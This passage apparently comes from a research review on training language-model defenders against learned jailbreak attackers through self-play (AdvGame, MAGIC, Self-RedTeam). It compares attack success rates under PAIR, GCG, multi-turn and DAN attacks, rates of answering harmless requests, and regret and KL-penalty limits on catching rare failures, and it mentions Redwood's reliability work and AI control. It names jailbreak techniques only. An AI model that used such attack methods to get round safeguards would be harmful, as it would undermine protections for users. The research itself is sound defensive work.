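The papers report different starting figures for the same model, probably because they use different judges and test settings. It is therefore safer to compare each result with its own starting point than with the other papers' results. This also applies to XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests, where neither AdvGame nor the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues lost more than 2 points. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answered 93.6% to 95.6% of the harmless requests, and in their tests the model answered 95.6% before training. They compare this with 81.2% for AdvGame, but they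 took that figure from the AdvGame paper, where the model scored 82.4% before training.

AdvGame's costs were larger on another model. After training, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8%.

Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They compared it with the original models, Self-RedTeam and two defences that act only when the model generates a reply, and reported better protection without a loss of helpfulness. By default, the same judge provided the training rewards and scored the final models, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's mistakes. However, Wen and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with GPT-4o's.

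The evidence that a learning attacker helps is mixed. On Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on fixed attacks, adding the same kind of conversational data to both. Self-play had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak (37.2% versus 50.5%) but not on DAN (10.6% versus 10.4%).

When Paulus and colleagues had the attacker learn only the output format and not how to attack better, attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Generating outputs with the latest models instead of the running averages raised the two rates to 49.5% and 19.9%. In AdvGame, stable training therefore mattered more than an attacker that improves.

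Fixed test prompts also make defenders look safer than they are. AdvGame reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after each reply, from 45.0% to 7.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. It reduced the success rate of GCG, a gradient-based search that produces unreadable text, only from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than the 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, an attack spread over several conversation turns still succeeded on 66% of requests against their 14B defender, down from 76%.

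### Attackers that repeat themselves

Microsoft's 14B attacker, when allowed several turns, succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, up from 60% before training. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it almost always used the same kind of framing and changed only the wording.

They tried two remedies that keep the choice of words more random. One raised a measure of diversity in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34 but reduced the attack's success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The other left both almost unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly, because neither remedy led to substantially different ones.

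The ideal KL-penalised attacker would avoid this collapse because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded strategies by the same factor, which keeps their relative frequency as it was in the reference model. GRPO departs from this ideal because it learns only from sampled outputs. With eight samples in a group, a strategy that the attacker uses 5% of the time is missing from 66% of groups. The successful strategies in those groups gain probability, and the missing one loses it even if it would have worked just as well.

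A defender that changes can counteract the collapse. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, presumably because each one stopped working as the defender adapted. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their diversity comparison against a fixed GPT-4.1, so it doesn't measure this effect. However, they also describe the attacker as narrow during joint training and suggest this may explain their defender's weaker results on DAN.

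### Average regret and rare, severe failures

Even if a defender had a regret guarantee of 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds, and some fixed defender never failed, the guarantee would still allow 100 rounds of complete failure. The regret theorem for mixtures of models turns this average into a worst-case guarantee by assuming that the attacker finds the worst attack in every round. A learned attacker only samples from its own distribution, so nobody knows how far its attacks fall short of the worst one.

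The guarantee is weaker when some failures are much worse than others. Hedge's bound requires losses between 0 and 1. If a catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 ordinary failures and has a loss of 1, an ordinary failure has a loss of 0.001. An average regret of 0.01 then allows a catastrophe every 100 rounds, or ten ordinary failures in every round. The bound falls as 1/√T, so making it 1,000 times smaller takes a million times as many rounds.

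The KL penalty also hides rare failures. Suppose prompts that cause a certain failure earn reward 1, all others earn 0, and β = 0.1. The table shows how often the ideal attacker generates the failure-causing prompts.

| Share of failure-causing prompts in the reference model | Share in the ideal attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% |

A smaller β would raise these shares, but the attacker must write a prompt once before it can learn to write it more often. Self-RedTeam's training set has 26,000 requests, and the attacker rewrites half of them. If the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a given prompt on each attempt, that prompt has a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in 13,000 attempts. The halving algorithm's bound counts failures instead of averaging them, but it allows up to 32 million failures for a network with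 a million 32-bit parameters.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to get as close as possible to zero failures on one narrow task. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that continued stories and a classifier that had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. Even before adversarial training, the classifier with a cautious threshold cut the rate of such continuations on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%.

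Human contractors could still find a failure in 20 minutes on average, or 13 with a tool that suggested changes to the text. After adversarial training on such failures, it took them 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The classifier's performance on ordinary stories did not change. The time attackers needed therefore showed a remaining weakness and an improvement that the average failure rate did not.

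Later that year, the team wrote in a follow-up that its first account of the project had been too positive. Redwood later concentrated on AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to limit the harm a model can do even if its training has failed. Learned attackers have since made it much easier to search for failures. An experiment with Self-RedTeam takes two to four hours on four GPUs and needs no contractors. But failure rates are still far above Redwood's target. Under the PAIR attack, about one harmful request in 14 (7.2%) still succeeds against a model trained with AdvGame.
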